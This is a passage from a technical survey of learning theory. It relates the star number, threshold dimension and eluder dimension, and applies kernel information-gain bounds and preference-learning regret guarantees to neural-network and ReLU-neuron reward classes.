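The star number can be much larger or much smaller than the threshold dimension, as in the following two classes on n inputs. The class of *single points* is the earlier class with one prize among n actions, together with the zero function. Its star number is n and its threshold dimension is 2. The class of *thresholds* contains the functions that are 0 up to some position on a line and 1 from there on. Its threshold dimension is n. Its star number is 2 because changing a function's value at a single input gives another function in the class only if that input is next to the switch from 0 to 1.

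The star number comes from *active learning*, where a learner has a pool of unlabelled inputs and tries to request as few labels as possible. Hanneke and Yang introduced it in 2015 and proved that the star number and the VC dimension together determine how many labels the best learner needs in the worst case. A simple learner goes through the pool in random order and requests a label only if the functions that fit all the labels so far disagree about the input. *The Star Number and Eluder Dimension* (Hanneke, 2024) explains that this learner needs about s·log n labels, up to further logarithmic factors, where s is the star number and n is the number of inputs in the pool.

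For thresholds, the learner needs a new label only if the input falls between the highest known 0 and the lowest known 1. The chance of this for the i-th input is at most 2/i, so a pool of a million inputs requires fewer than 30 labels on average. For single points, if the true function is zero everywhere, the learner has to request all million labels.

If an adversary chooses the order of the inputs, the same learner can need as many labels as the eluder dimension. Suppose the true function is zero everywhere and the inputs of the threshold class arrive from left to right. Each input could be the first with label 1, so the learner must request every label.

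The threshold dimension matters for *online learning*, where the learner predicts each label before seeing it and an adversary chooses the inputs. The *Littlestone dimension* is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner when some function in the class fits all the labels. For single points it is 1, since a learner can predict 0 until it sees the one exception. For thresholds it is about log₂n, because the adversary can keep choosing the middle of the remaining interval. Results by Shelah and Hodges show that the Littlestone dimension is at least about the logarithm of the threshold dimension and at most 2 to the power of the threshold dimension, so the two are both finite or both infinite.

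Single points are therefore easy to predict but hard to search. Thresholds are hard to predict, but searching them is trivial in a bandit problem because the rightmost action is always best. An optimistic learner could still try all n actions from left to right if it breaks ties badly.

### Every long sequence contains one of the two patterns

Li and colleagues proved that a yes-or-no class has finite eluder dimension exactly when its star number and threshold dimension are both finite. Their proof uses Ramsey theory, which studies the regular patterns that must appear in any large enough structure. For example, any group of six people includes three who all know each other or three who are all strangers.

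Take an eluder sequence and colour each pair of its inputs. For i < j, the pair is red if fᵢ agrees with the base at xⱼ and blue if it differs. These are exactly the question marks in the table. If the sequence has at least 2^(2k−3) inputs, we can find k of them whose pairs all have the same colour:

1. Pick the first input. Its pairs with the later inputs are red or blue, so keep the inputs in the larger of the two groups and discard the rest.
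2. Repeat this with the inputs that remain. Each step removes the picked input and at most half of the others, so there are enough inputs for 2k − 2 picks.
3. Each pick except the last has the same colour in its pairs with all later picks. At least k − 1 of these 2k − 3 picks share a colour. Together with the last pick, they form the set of k.

If all the pairs are red, each function differs from the base only at its own input, so the set is a star. If they are all blue, each function differs at its own input and at every later one, so the set is a threshold sequence. An eluder sequence that contains neither pattern at length M + 1 must therefore be shorter than 2^(2M−1), which is half of 4^M. This gives

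max(star, threshold) ≤ eluder ≤ 4^max(star, threshold).

For example, every eluder sequence of a million inputs contains a star or a threshold sequence of length at least 11.

The lower bound is exact for both single points and thresholds. The upper bound is exponentially larger, and Li and colleagues show that no polynomial bound can replace it. They take a table with N rows and fill in each question mark with a fair coin flip. The eluder dimension is N for every outcome of the flips. But for a given set of k inputs and k functions to form a star or a threshold sequence, about k²/2 flips must all match the required pattern. There are about N^(2k) ways to choose the set, so for k above a constant multiple of log N, some table contains no star or threshold sequence of size k.

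With N equal to a million, their estimate limits patterns to length 80 when the base is constant, and they show that changing the base can at most double this limit. Some class therefore has eluder dimension one million, while its star number and threshold dimension are at most 160.

### Infinite classes and sign rank

Hanneke later found an even simpler test for finiteness. If a yes-or-no class F has |F| functions, then

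log₂|F| ≤ eluder ≤ |F| − 1.

For the upper bound, each input in an eluder sequence needs a different function, and none of these can be the base. For the lower bound, choose an input where the functions in the class disagree and keep those that give the more common answer. Repeat with the remaining functions until only one is left. Each step keeps at least half of them, so this takes at least log₂|F| steps. The chosen inputs form an eluder sequence with the last function as the base.

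If the class is infinite, one of the two answers always leaves infinitely many functions, so the process never ends. Every infinite yes-or-no class therefore has an infinite eluder sequence, and so its eluder dimension is infinite. By contrast, *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2024) gives a class that has arbitrarily large finite stars but no infinite one.

Hanneke also proves that the star number times the Littlestone dimension is at least log₂|F|. If F is infinite, at least one of these numbers must therefore be infinite, and in that sense the class is hard for active learning or for online prediction.

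The lower bound also clarifies how far a class with small eluder dimension can be from linear. The *sign rank* of a class is the smallest number of features with which flat boundaries through the origin can reproduce all its functions. The parity functions on d signs have eluder dimension d but sign rank at least 2^(d/2). Li and colleagues looked for a larger separation and proved that for every N there is a class on N inputs with

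- eluder dimension 4, measured from the constant function 1, and
- sign rank at least of order N^(1/9)/log N.

The proof compares two counts. At most about 2^(rN log N) of the N-by-N tables of signs have sign rank r or less, up to a constant in the exponent. When r is small, this is far fewer than the number of tables with eluder dimension at most 4 from the constant base, which is at least about 2^(N^(10/9)). To construct these, Li and colleagues start with a table that has about N^(10/9) entries of +1, placed so that no sequence of length 5 fits. Changing any of these entries to −1 cannot create a longer sequence, so every subset of the +1s gives another valid table. The sign rank grows slowly, since N^(1/9) is only 10 when N is a billion.

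The fixed base is essential. The class of n single points has dimension n when measured from the zero function, but dimension 2 when measured from the function that is 1 everywhere, because no function in the class equals 1 at two inputs. Li and colleagues conjectured that a similar separation holds when the eluder dimension is defined as the largest value over all bases, and Li repeated the conjecture in 2025.

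Hanneke's bound rules this out. A class with eluder dimension k has at most 2^k functions. Its sign rank is also at most 2^k, since we can use each function's value as a feature. So if k is constant, the sign rank cannot grow with N. The parity functions therefore give the largest possible separation, which is exponential, up to the constant in the exponent.

### Comparisons without noise

Linear classifiers in two or more dimensions have an infinite star number and an infinite threshold dimension if the boundary need not pass through the origin. For the star number, Hanneke places any number of points on a circle, where a line can separate each one from all the others. For the threshold dimension, we can place any number of points along a straight line and move the boundary past them one at a time.

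Suppose people compare items without error, so x beats x′ exactly when f(x) > f(x′). For a linear reward this means ⟨θ, x − x′⟩ > 0, which is a linear classifier on x − x′ with its boundary through the origin. With one feature, only the sign of θ matters, and the eluder dimension of the comparisons is finite. With two or more features it is infinite, even though the linear reward has a small eluder dimension at every positive scale.

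To see this for two features, suppose θ₁ is positive. Let x have s more of the second feature than x′ and t·s less of the first. Then x wins exactly when θ₂/θ₁ is greater than t. If θ₂ is zero, x loses for t = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, but after each loss, some positive ratio fits all the losses so far and would make x win the next duel. These duels therefore form an infinite threshold sequence. The star number stays small with two features, but it is also infinite with three or more, because a fixed difference in the third feature offsets the boundary.

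By Hanneke's theorem, the same holds for any reward class that can rank the items in infinitely many ways. Nearly every useful class can do this if the items vary continuously, so the eluder dimension is usually infinite for noise-free comparisons.

But the learning problem can still be very easy. Suppose the items are the unit vectors in the plane and θ is also a unit vector, at an unknown angle between 0 and 1 radian. The learner plays the two items at the ends of this interval. The winner is the one closer to θ, so the duel halves the interval, and the learner repeats this with the half that remains. When the interval has width w, the average loss of the two items is at most w²/4. The total average regret over any number of rounds is therefore at most

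1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3.

The infinite eluder sequence consists of duels whose reward differences shrink towards zero. A yes-or-no answer does not reflect the size of the difference, so the combinatorial dimension counts every duel equally. The real-valued dimension ignores differences below ε. It applies again when preferences are noisy and the probability of winning varies smoothly with the reward difference.

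Some classes with an infinite or very large dimension are hard to learn. For the cap rewards of a single ReLU neuron, duels against a fixed item outside the caps form a star, and finding the hidden cap takes exponentially many rounds even without noise.

### What changes for real-valued rewards

Both patterns also appear in real-valued classes. In a real-valued star, as Li and colleagues define it, each function differs from the base by more than ε at its own input, and its squared differences at all the other inputs sum to at most ε². In a real-valued threshold sequence, each function differs from the base by more than ε at its own input and at every later one, and its squared differences at earlier inputs sum to at most ε². The caps of a ReLU neuron form a star, and the doubling inputs for a linear reward in one dimension form a threshold sequence.

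These definitions are useful in their own right. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025), for example, uses the real-valued star number and eluder dimension to bound a quantity called the disagreement coefficient, which controls label costs in active learning. But the bound of 4^max(star, threshold) fails for them. Li and colleagues show this with N inputs, N functions and a base of zero, where fⱼ has the values

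- 0 at every input before xⱼ,
- just over ε at xⱼ,
- 0.99ε at every later input.

All N inputs form an eluder sequence. The threshold dimension from this base is 1, because 0.99ε is too small to count as a difference. The star number is only 2, because the squares of two such values sum to about 1.96ε², which is too much to count as near-agreement. The question-mark entries here fall between 0 and 1, which can't happen in a yes-or-no class.

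The class still looks like a set of thresholds, with threshold dimension N at scale 0.98ε. Li and colleagues leave open how to adapt the Ramsey argument in general. A direct calculation, not taken from a published theorem, shows that the argument works if the threshold sequence is allowed a smaller scale.

Take an eluder sequence at scale ε with at least k²·2^(2k−3) inputs.

1. For each function fᵢ, fewer than k² earlier inputs can have a difference above ε/k, since the squares sum to at most ε². We can therefore sort the inputs, in order, into k² bins so that no function has such a difference at an earlier input in its own bin. One bin receives at least 2^(2k−3) inputs.
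2. Within that bin, colour a pair blue if the earlier input's function differs from the base by more than ε/√k at the later input, and red otherwise. The previous argument gives k inputs whose pairs all have the same colour.
3. If the pairs are red, each function's differences at the other k − 1 inputs are at most ε/√k, so their squares sum to less than ε². The inputs form a star at scale ε.
4. If the pairs are blue, each function differs by more than ε/√k from its own input onwards. Its earlier differences are at most ε/k, so their squares sum to less than ε²/k. The inputs form a threshold sequence at scale ε/√k.

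The eluder dimension is therefore finite at every scale exactly when both the star number and the threshold dimension are. A sequence of a million inputs contains a star of length 8 at scale ε or a threshold sequence of length 8 at scale 0.35ε.

Hanneke gives a different test, based on the covering number N(F, α) that also appears in the confidence radius β. For rewards between 0 and 1,

2·ln N(F, 3ε) / ln(4·ln N(F, 3ε)/ε²) ≤ dim(F, ε) ≤ 4·N(F, ε/4),

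with the left side rounded down. The eluder dimension is therefore finite at every scale exactly when all the covering numbers are.

The proof of the upper bound resembles the Lipschitz argument for neural networks, but it groups functions near the same covering function instead of inputs in the same cell. Any two functions in a group lie within ε/2 of each other, so by the same sum of squares each covering function can account for at most four inputs. The lower bound uses the halving argument for yes-or-no classes, with a fine grid of possible values instead of two answers.

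The two bounds can be very far apart. If the logarithm of the covering number is 100 at both scales, as it roughly is for a ReLU neuron with 20 inputs and ε = 0.01, the bounds allow any dimension from 13 to about 10⁴⁴. The upper bound also grows exponentially with the number of weights in a network. For wide networks, the bound based on the Lipschitz constant is much smaller, because its exponent is the number of inputs.

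## Kernel rewards and information gain

A reward class can have infinitely many weights and still have a moderate eluder dimension, provided most of the weights have little effect on the reward. The standard examples come from kernels. A *kernel* k(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are, and it equals the inner product of two feature vectors, which may have infinitely many entries:

k(x, x′) = ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩.

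The rewards are linear in these features, so f(x) = ⟨θ, φ(x)⟩. The functions of this form make up a *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, and the norm of f is the length of the shortest weight vector θ that produces it. The reward class is the ball of functions with norm at most R.

Two kernels are especially common. The *squared-exponential* kernel is exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)), where r is the distance between two inputs and ℓ is a fixed length scale. The *Matérn* kernel has an extra parameter ν, the smoothness, and for ν = 2.5 it is (1 + s + s²/3)·e^(−s), where s = √5·r/ℓ. Larger values of ν give smoother rewards, and the squared-exponential kernel is the limit as ν goes to infinity. Both kernels equal 1 when x = x′, so every feature vector has length 1.

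### Two classes with infinitely many weights

Linear rewards with weights of length at most R have infinite eluder dimension, for any ε below R, on an infinite list of perpendicular unit vectors e₁, e₂, e₃, and so on. If the learner may play any unit vector, the problem contains a linear problem in every finite dimension d. The lower bound of order d√T for duels then applies with d close to √T, so no learner can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T.

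With R = 1 and ε = 0.01, shortening the inputs to e₁, e₂/2, e₃/3 and so on leaves the class's weights unchanged but limits the reward at the j-th input to at most 1/j. Only the first 99 inputs can have a reward above ε, so the eluder dimension measured from the zero function is exactly 99.

For a general kernel, the *eigenvalues* play the role of these shrinking lengths. Under mild conditions a kernel can be written as

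k(x, x′) = Σⱼ ρⱼ·ψⱼ(x)·ψⱼ(x′),

where the eigenvalues ρ₁ ≥ ρ₂ ≥ … are positive and the functions ψⱼ all have the same average size. The j-th feature is √ρⱼ·ψⱼ(x), so a function of bounded norm can make little use of features with small eigenvalues.

### Information gain

Suppose we draw a function at random from a *Gaussian process* with kernel k, which means that its values at any list of inputs are jointly normal with covariances given by k. We then observe it at T inputs, with normal noise of variance λ. The observations reveal

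½·log det(I + K/λ)

units of information about the function, where K is the T-by-T table of kernel values between the inputs. The *maximum information gain* γ_T is the largest value of this expression over all choices of T inputs.

If all T inputs are the same, the determinant is 1 + T/λ, so with λ = 0.01 a thousand observations give a gain of about 5.8. If the inputs have no similarity, as with the perpendicular vectors, no observation helps to predict another. K is then the identity matrix, and the gain is (T/2)·log(1 + 1/λ), or about 2,300 for the same T and λ. The gain grows like log T in the first case and in proportion to T in the second.

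### The determinant argument without a fixed dimension

The proof of the bound for linear rewards uses a determinant that grows by a factor of more than 3/2 with each surprise. This growth factor does not depend on the number of features, d, which enters only through the upper bound on the determinant. For kernels, the information gain provides that upper bound instead. *A Short Note on the Relationship of Information Gain and Eluder Dimension* (Huang, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) extends this argument to a two-sided result.

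Set λ = ε²/(4R²), the same value as in the linear proof. Let Gₙ be the maximum of log det(I + K/λ) over n inputs, which is twice the information gain. For a constant c, let n(c) be the smallest n for which Gₙ ≤ c·n. At this number of observations the gain has clearly stopped growing in proportion to n. Then

dim(F, ε) < n(log(3/2)).

For the other direction, suppose that adding an input with feature vector x to the data raises the log-determinant by more than log 2. Then xᵀV⁻¹x > 1, where V is the earlier data matrix. The two weight vectors ±(ε/2)·V⁻¹x/√(xᵀV⁻¹x) have length at most R, nearly agree on the earlier inputs and differ by more than ε at the new one. The new input is therefore ε-independent of the earlier inputs.

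To get a long sequence of such inputs, take the n inputs with the largest joint gain and order them greedily, each time choosing the one that adds most. The increments can only shrink along the way, so all those above log 2 come first, and they form an eluder sequence. Counting them gives, for any c > log 2 and ε < 2R,

dim(F, ε) > (n(c) − 1)·(c − log 2) / (log(1 + 4R²/ε²) − log 2).

Huang and colleagues describe the two quantities as equivalent up to constant factors, but the denominator of the lower bound grows like log(R/ε). With R = 1, ε = 0.01 and c = 1, the lower bound is about 3% of n(1).

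The noise variance λ in this result depends on ε, not on the noise in the learner's observations, and it can be extremely small. Huang and colleagues compare two guarantees for reinforcement learning with kernels. One uses the information gain at a noise variance near 1, and the other uses the eluder dimension at a scale of order T^(−5), which corresponds to λ of order T^(−10). For eigenvalues that shrink like j^(−50) and d = 20, their formulas give regret of order T^0.80 using the information gain and T^0.93 using the eluder dimension.

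### How fast the gain grows

*On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny, 2020) bounds the information gain by splitting the kernel's features into two groups. The first m features behave like a linear class with m weights and contribute at most about m·log T. The rest contribute at most about T/λ times the sum of their eigenvalues. Choosing m so that the two contributions are roughly equal gives the tightest bound.

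For the Matérn kernel, ρⱼ shrinks like j^(−b) with b = (2ν + d)/d. The eigenvalues after the m-th sum to about m^(1−b), and setting m equal to T·m^(1−b) gives m = T^(1/b). For the squared-exponential kernel, ρⱼ shrinks like exp(−j^(1/d)), so m only has to be about (log T)^d.

The same bound also gives an upper bound on the eluder dimension. Up to logarithms, it depends on T/λ, so for the Matérn kernel Gₙ grows like (n/λ)^(1/b). Setting this equal to n and substituting λ = ε²/(4R²) gives n of order (R/ε)^(d/ν). The upper bounds below omit constants and, for the Matérn kernel, logarithms.

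| Class | Information gain after T rounds | Eluder dimension at scale ε |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, d features | d·log T | d·log(R/ε) |
| Squared-exponential | (log T)^(d+1) | (log(R/ε))^(d+1) |
| Matérn | T^(d/(2ν+d)) | (R/ε)^(d/ν) |

The proof assumes that the functions ψⱼ are uniformly bounded. Iwazaki (2026), in *Tighter Regret Lower Bound for Gaussian Process Bandits with Squared Exponential Kernel*, points out that nobody has proved this for Matérn kernels on general domains, but a weaker bound that doesn't need the assumption has the same power of T. The kernel that describes very wide ReLU networks close to their initial weights has the same eigenvalue decay as a Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2 on the sphere, so its information gain grows like T^((d−1)/d).

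In 20 dimensions, the bound grows as (log T)²¹, which, ignoring constants, is larger than T until T reaches about 4 × 10⁴¹ rounds. Iwazaki improves the bound by a factor of (log log T)^d, which lowers this threshold to about 5 × 10²⁴ rounds.

### Smoothness 2.5 in 20 dimensions

The information gain of the Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5 and d = 20 grows like T^0.8. Whether a regret bound is useful depends on how the gain enters the bound.

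GP-UCB, the standard optimistic algorithm, plays the action that maximizes the estimated reward plus α times the estimate's standard deviation. The squared standard deviations at the chosen actions sum to at most order γ_T, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality regret is of order α·√(γ_T·T). If the reward is a random draw from the Gaussian process, α only needs to be of order √(log T). For a fixed reward with bounded norm, the known proofs require α of order √γ_T, because the learner's choice of inputs depends on earlier noise. The bound is then γ_T·√T, which is T^1.3 here and therefore trivial. It becomes useful only if ν is above d/2, which is 10 here.

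Other algorithms collect observations in batches and choose each batch's inputs without using the rewards from that batch. This removes the extra factor and lowers the regret bound to √(γ_T·T), up to logarithms. In the example the bound is T^0.9, so average regret falls to a tenth of its initial level after about 10¹⁰ rounds, ignoring constants. Older estimates of the information gain made this bound nearly useless. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009), which introduced GP-UCB, has d(d + 1) in place of d in the exponent of its estimate. For random draws from the process, the regret bound is then T^0.994, and the same reduction would take 10¹⁷⁰ rounds.

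The eluder bound also depends on the choice of ε. At the usual choice, ε = 1/T, the dimension can be of order T⁸, which makes the bound vacuous. If the confidence radius β is of order γ_T, a direct calculation shows that the best choice is ε = T^(−0.02), which gives a regret bound of order T^0.98. This is sublinear, but the corresponding bound on average regret takes 10⁵⁰ rounds to fall by a factor of ten.

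No algorithm can improve on T^0.9. Cai and Scarlett (2020), in *On Lower Bounds for Standard and Robust Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, prove this by hiding a single smooth bump. A Matérn ball of radius R contains bumps of height ε and width of order (ε/R)^(1/ν), and about (R/ε)^(d/ν) of them fit side by side. They form a star, so the exponent d/ν in the table is correct. With noisy rewards, a learner needs about 1/ε² observations at each possible location to tell whether a bump is there. Finding it takes on the order of

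ε^(−2)·(R/ε)^(d/ν)

rounds, which is ε^(−10) for R = 1 in the example. A learner with T rounds can miss bumps of height T^(−0.1), and so it can lose T^0.9 in total. The high eluder dimension of this class therefore reflects a search that every algorithm has to make.

For the squared-exponential kernel, the best algorithms have regret of order √(T·(log T)^d), up to logarithmic factors whose power doesn't depend on d. The general lower bound has (log T)^(d/2) in place of (log T)^d. With d = 20 and a million rounds, the two bounds differ by a factor of about 500,000. Iwazaki closes most of this gap for inputs on a sphere, with a lower bound of order √(T·(log T)^d/(log log T)^d).

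### The norm of a cap reward

A ReLU neuron with 20 inputs has only 21 parameters, yet its eluder dimension is at least 3 × 10¹⁶ at ε = 0.01. To compare it with the kernel classes, we need the norm of a cap reward.

A cap reward has infinite norm in the squared-exponential space. Functions in that space are so smooth that any function that is zero on an open region must be zero everywhere, and a cap reward is zero on most of the ball. Cai and Scarlett note that even a perfectly smooth bump has infinite norm if it is zero outside a small region.

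The Matérn norm is also infinite when d is at least 3, because of the kink at the edge of the cap. It weights a function's component at frequency ω by about ω^(ν+d/2). Across a kink, the components shrink only like ω^(−2), so the sum of the squared weighted components is finite only if ν + d/2 is below 3/2. By the same calculation, the norm is infinite for every ReLU neuron with a kink inside the domain, including the bias-free neurons that are easy to learn.

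Rounding off the kink makes the Matérn norm finite. According to Cai and Scarlett, a smooth bump of height ε and width w has norm at most of order ε·w^(−ν), and rescaling the bump shows that the norm does grow at this rate as w shrinks. The radius of a cap is about √(2ε), so a rounded cap has norm of order

ε·(2ε)^(−ν/2),

times a constant that depends on ν and d. For ν = 2 the powers of ε cancel. A Matérn ball of fixed radius then contains rounded caps of every small height, and its eluder dimension on the (d − 1)-dimensional surface of the sphere grows like ε^(−(d−1)/2), just as the neuron's caps do.

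A smoother kernel gives a smaller eluder dimension for a given R, but R must be larger for the class to contain the caps. With ν = d = 20, the eluder dimension is of order R/ε. At ε = 0.01, a rounded cap has a norm of about 10¹⁵, ignoring constants. Setting R to this norm gives a dimension of order 10¹⁷, similar to the number of caps.

No other kernel can avoid this. If a kernel space contains all the caps with norm at most R, then by the theorem of Huang and colleagues, the log-determinant at λ = ε²/(4R²) must grow by at least log(3/2) per observation, on average, until there are more observations than caps. Kernel methods therefore have moderate dimension only because they exclude these rewards or give them an enormous norm.

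### Kernel rewards with preference feedback

As with linear rewards, the difference f(x) − f(x′) = ⟨θ, φ(x) − φ(x′)⟩ is itself a kernel reward on pairs of inputs, with the same weights and norm. Its kernel, called the *dueling kernel*, takes two pairs and returns the inner product of their feature differences.

The growth rates in the table still apply to duels with dimension d, even though a pair has 2d coordinates. For any vectors a and b, the matrix (a − b)(a − b)ᵀ is at most 2aaᵀ + 2bbᵀ, meaning that its quadratic form is no larger in any direction. T duels therefore provide at most as much information gain as 2T direct observations with half the noise variance.

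Ben Yahmed and colleagues compare their algorithm with three earlier ones for duels with kernel rewards. Xu and colleagues (2024) keep one item from the previous round and choose a challenger optimistically. Pásztor and colleagues (2024) choose the pair by treating the duel as a game between two players. The bounds below omit logarithmic factors, and some contain κ, the constant that reflects the flat ends of the logistic curve.

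| Algorithm | Regret bound | Power of T for ν = 2.5, d = 20 | Sublinear for Matérn kernels if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | (γ_T·T)^(3/4) | 1.35 | ν > d |
| Pásztor and colleagues | κ²·γ_T·√T | 1.3 | ν > d/2 |
| Ben Yahmed and colleagues | γ_T·√T + κ·γ_T³ | 2.4 | ν > d |

All three bounds are trivial in the example. Kayal and colleagues (2025) remove the dependence on κ with a phased algorithm. Phased algorithms achieve a bound of √(γ_T·T) when the learner sees rewards directly, and a preference bound of the same form would be T^0.9 here.

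For the squared-exponential kernel, the exponents of T in the table's three bounds are 3/4, 1/2 and 1/2. In the third bound, κ multiplies only a power of log T for this kernel, so it matters less as T grows.

The Matérn rate of Ben Yahmed and colleagues is less secure. They bound their version of the eluder dimension by the information gain at a noise variance proportional to ε, and their theorem sets ε = 1/T², but they then use the growth rate of γ_T for a fixed noise variance. When the variance shrinks like 1/T², the bound on the gain is of order T^(3d/(2ν+d)) instead of T^(d/(2ν+d)), so the stated rate does not follow from the theorem as written. For the squared-exponential kernel, the change affects only constants.

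They also test the algorithms on a function with many local peaks, using a Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5, 30 actions and 2,000 rounds. Their algorithm and that of Kayal and colleagues have similar regret, and the other two have clearly higher regret. The function has a single input, so the information gain grows only like T^(1/6), and the experiment gives no evidence about high-dimensional rewards.

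## What published preference-learning guarantees say when the reward is a neural network

Several theorems on learning from preferences allow any class of reward or preference functions and state their bounds in terms of the class's eluder dimension. They apply to neural networks with bounded weights and inputs, because the eluder dimension of such a class is finite at every scale. But the papers calculate the dimension only for linear classes and closely related ones. For a single ReLU neuron, the usual choice of scale makes the bound at least as large as the worst possible regret.

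### Comparing whole trajectories

In reinforcement learning, each action also changes the situation, or *state*, the learner faces next. A *trajectory* is the list of states and actions over the H steps of an episode, and a *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. *Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) studies a learner that runs two policies in each of K episodes and then finds out which of the two trajectories a person prefers.

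The probability that one trajectory beats another is modeled as an unknown function of the pair. This function can belong to any known class, as long as the probabilities of the two possible outcomes add up to 1. The preferences don't have to come from rewards, but some policy must beat every other policy with probability at least 1/2. The learner chooses two policies in each episode. Regret is the amount by which the winning policy's chance of beating each chosen policy exceeds 1/2, added up over both choices and all episodes.

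The algorithm fits the preferences and the state changes by least squares, keeps every policy that could still be near-optimal, and runs the two whose comparison is most uncertain. Its regret is of order poly(dH)·√K up to logarithms, where d combines the eluder dimensions and log covering numbers of the preference class and the state-change class.

Chen and colleagues show that the dimension is small for linear preferences, for generalised linear preferences and for state changes that are linear in known features. They also prove a nearly matching lower bound for the linear case. Long trajectories do not raise the dimension in that case, because if the reward at each step is linear in d features, the total reward is linear in the sums of those features and there are still only d weights to learn.

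The cap construction still works when a ReLU neuron gives the reward at each step. It uses trajectories that are identical except at one step, which ranges over the centres of the caps. The eluder dimension is therefore at least the number of caps, whatever the horizon H.

### Querying only when the best action is uncertain

People's time is expensive, so a learner may want to ask for fewer comparisons. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*, let the learner decide in each round whether to ask an expert to compare two of the A available actions. Let Δ be the smallest margin by which the best action is preferred to any other, over all contexts. Up to logarithms and other factors, their bounds are

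Regret ≤ min(√T, D/Δ) and Queries ≤ min(T, D²/Δ²),

where D is the eluder dimension of the class of preference functions.

The algorithm, AURORA, works as follows.

1. It keeps every preference function that is close to the predictions of a regression oracle on the comparisons so far.
2. It lists the actions that are best under at least one of these functions. If the list has only one action, it plays that action without a query.
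3. Otherwise it asks for a comparison. At first it samples uniformly from the list. Once the total uncertainty over its queries passes a threshold of order √(AT), up to a factor for the oracle's error, it switches to a rule similar to inverse-gap weighting.

The algorithm makes a query only when some function it has not ruled out ranks another action at least as high as the true best one. That function differs from the true one by at least Δ on that comparison, so the eluder dimension matters only at scales of about Δ and above, however large T is.

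The √T part of the regret bound depends on how well the oracle predicts, as SquareCB's bound does, and not on the eluder dimension, so it is useful for neural rewards when there are few actions. For a neuron with 20 inputs, an oracle that averages over a fine grid of neurons has a total error on the order of 100. If regret is of order √(A·T·100), as it would be for SquareCB, then with two actions the average regret falls to 0.1 after about 20,000 rounds, ignoring constants.

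The other parts of the bounds give almost no help. In the earlier two-action problem with 8.7 million well-separated contexts, the safe action has reward 0.05 and the risky one has reward 0.1 or 0, so the margin is 0.05 in every context and D/Δ is about 1.7 × 10⁸. The regret bound therefore stays at √T, and the query bound at T, until T reaches about 3 × 10¹⁶. Before then, the theorem guarantees low regret but does not guarantee that the learner saves any queries.

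Sekhari and colleagues give examples of the oracle's error, which is of order log|F| for a finite class and d·log T for a linear one. They describe the case as favourable when the eluder dimension is small and the gap is large.

### Ten queries on logged data

A learner may also have a large set of recorded trajectories without any rewards and a small budget of K comparisons. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, bound how far the learned policy falls short of the best one by the sum of two errors. One comes from having only N recorded trajectories and shrinks like 1/√N. The other comes from having only K comparisons and is of order

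√( κ · D · log(K·|ΔR|) / (K·(1 − γ)) ).

ΔR is the class of differences in total reward between two trajectories, and D is its eluder dimension at scale 1/K. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The constant κ accounts for the flat ends of the link function.

The only example of ΔR that the OPRIDE paper gives is generalised linear, included "to show that our analysis in Section 4 is general", but its experiments train neural networks. On ten simulated robot-arm tasks with ten comparisons each, OPRIDE scores an average of 65.3, against 57.0 for the best of four other methods. On six maze tasks, the averages are 56.8 and 52.8.

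The theorem cannot explain these results if the reward class contains the caps of a 20-input neuron. With K = 10 the scale is 0.1, and about 8.7 million caps of that height fit on the sphere. For γ = 0.99, the error term is at least 9,000 even without κ and the logarithm, but no policy can fall short by more than 100. The theorem also covers an idealised version of the algorithm that compares pairs of policies chosen from explicit confidence sets, whereas the experiments use a small ensemble of networks to pick pairs of recorded trajectories.

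Yang and colleagues argue that their query rule depends on the eluder dimension of the optimal value functions, which they expect to be much smaller than that of the rewards. If so, this could help explain why ten comparisons are enough. But their theorem still uses the eluder dimension of the reward differences.

### Preferences that form a cycle

The *generalised bilinear preference model* can represent cycles, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, give each action a known vector φ of d features and set

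P(action 1 beats action 2) = μ( φ₁ᵀ Θ φ₂ ),

where μ is an increasing link and Θ is an unknown matrix with Θᵀ = −Θ. With two features and Θ = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]], the expression φ₁ᵀΘφ₂ for unit vectors is the sine of the angle from φ₁ to φ₂. Three actions placed 120 degrees apart then form a cycle, and with a logistic link each beats the next about 70% of the time.

No action need be best in such a model, so Lee and colleagues measure regret by how much the learner's policy could lose to its strongest opponent. They also subtract a penalty from the objective, for example for moving away from a reference policy. The penalty makes the loss depend on the square of the error in Θ, and a simple greedy method has regret of order

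min( η·d⁴·(log T)²/C, d²·√(T/C) ),

up to further logarithms. Here 1/η is the strength of the penalty, and C is a positive constant that depends on how well the available actions cover the features. A second method first explores and then commits to one policy. Its bound depends on C and the rank of Θ, with no explicit factor of d.

These bounds do not need an eluder dimension, but it would be small. φ₁ᵀΘφ₂ is linear in the entries of Θ, and only d(d − 1)/2 of those entries are free, so the preferences form a generalised linear class with that many weights. The features could come from the frozen layers of a network, but the model does not cover a network that is still learning its features.

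### None of the examples is a trained network

| Source | Feedback | Complexity measure | Scale | Guarantee, up to logarithms | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | One of two trajectories wins | Eluder dimensions of preferences and state changes | A parameter α set in the analysis | Regret poly(dH)·√K | Linear, generalised linear, linear mixtures |
| Sekhari and colleagues | Optional comparison of two actions | Eluder dimension D of preferences | About Δ | Regret min(√T, D/Δ), queries min(T, D²/Δ²) | Finite and linear, for the oracle's error |
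| Yang and colleagues | K comparisons of recorded trajectories | Eluder dimension D of reward differences | 1/K | Preference error √(κD/(K(1 − γ))) | Generalised linear |
| Lee and colleagues | One of two actions wins | Number of features and rank | None | Regret d²·√(T/C), or polylogarithmic in T | Bilinear in known features |

The bound of Ben Yahmed and colleagues also holds for general reward classes, and they apply it to linear and kernel rewards.

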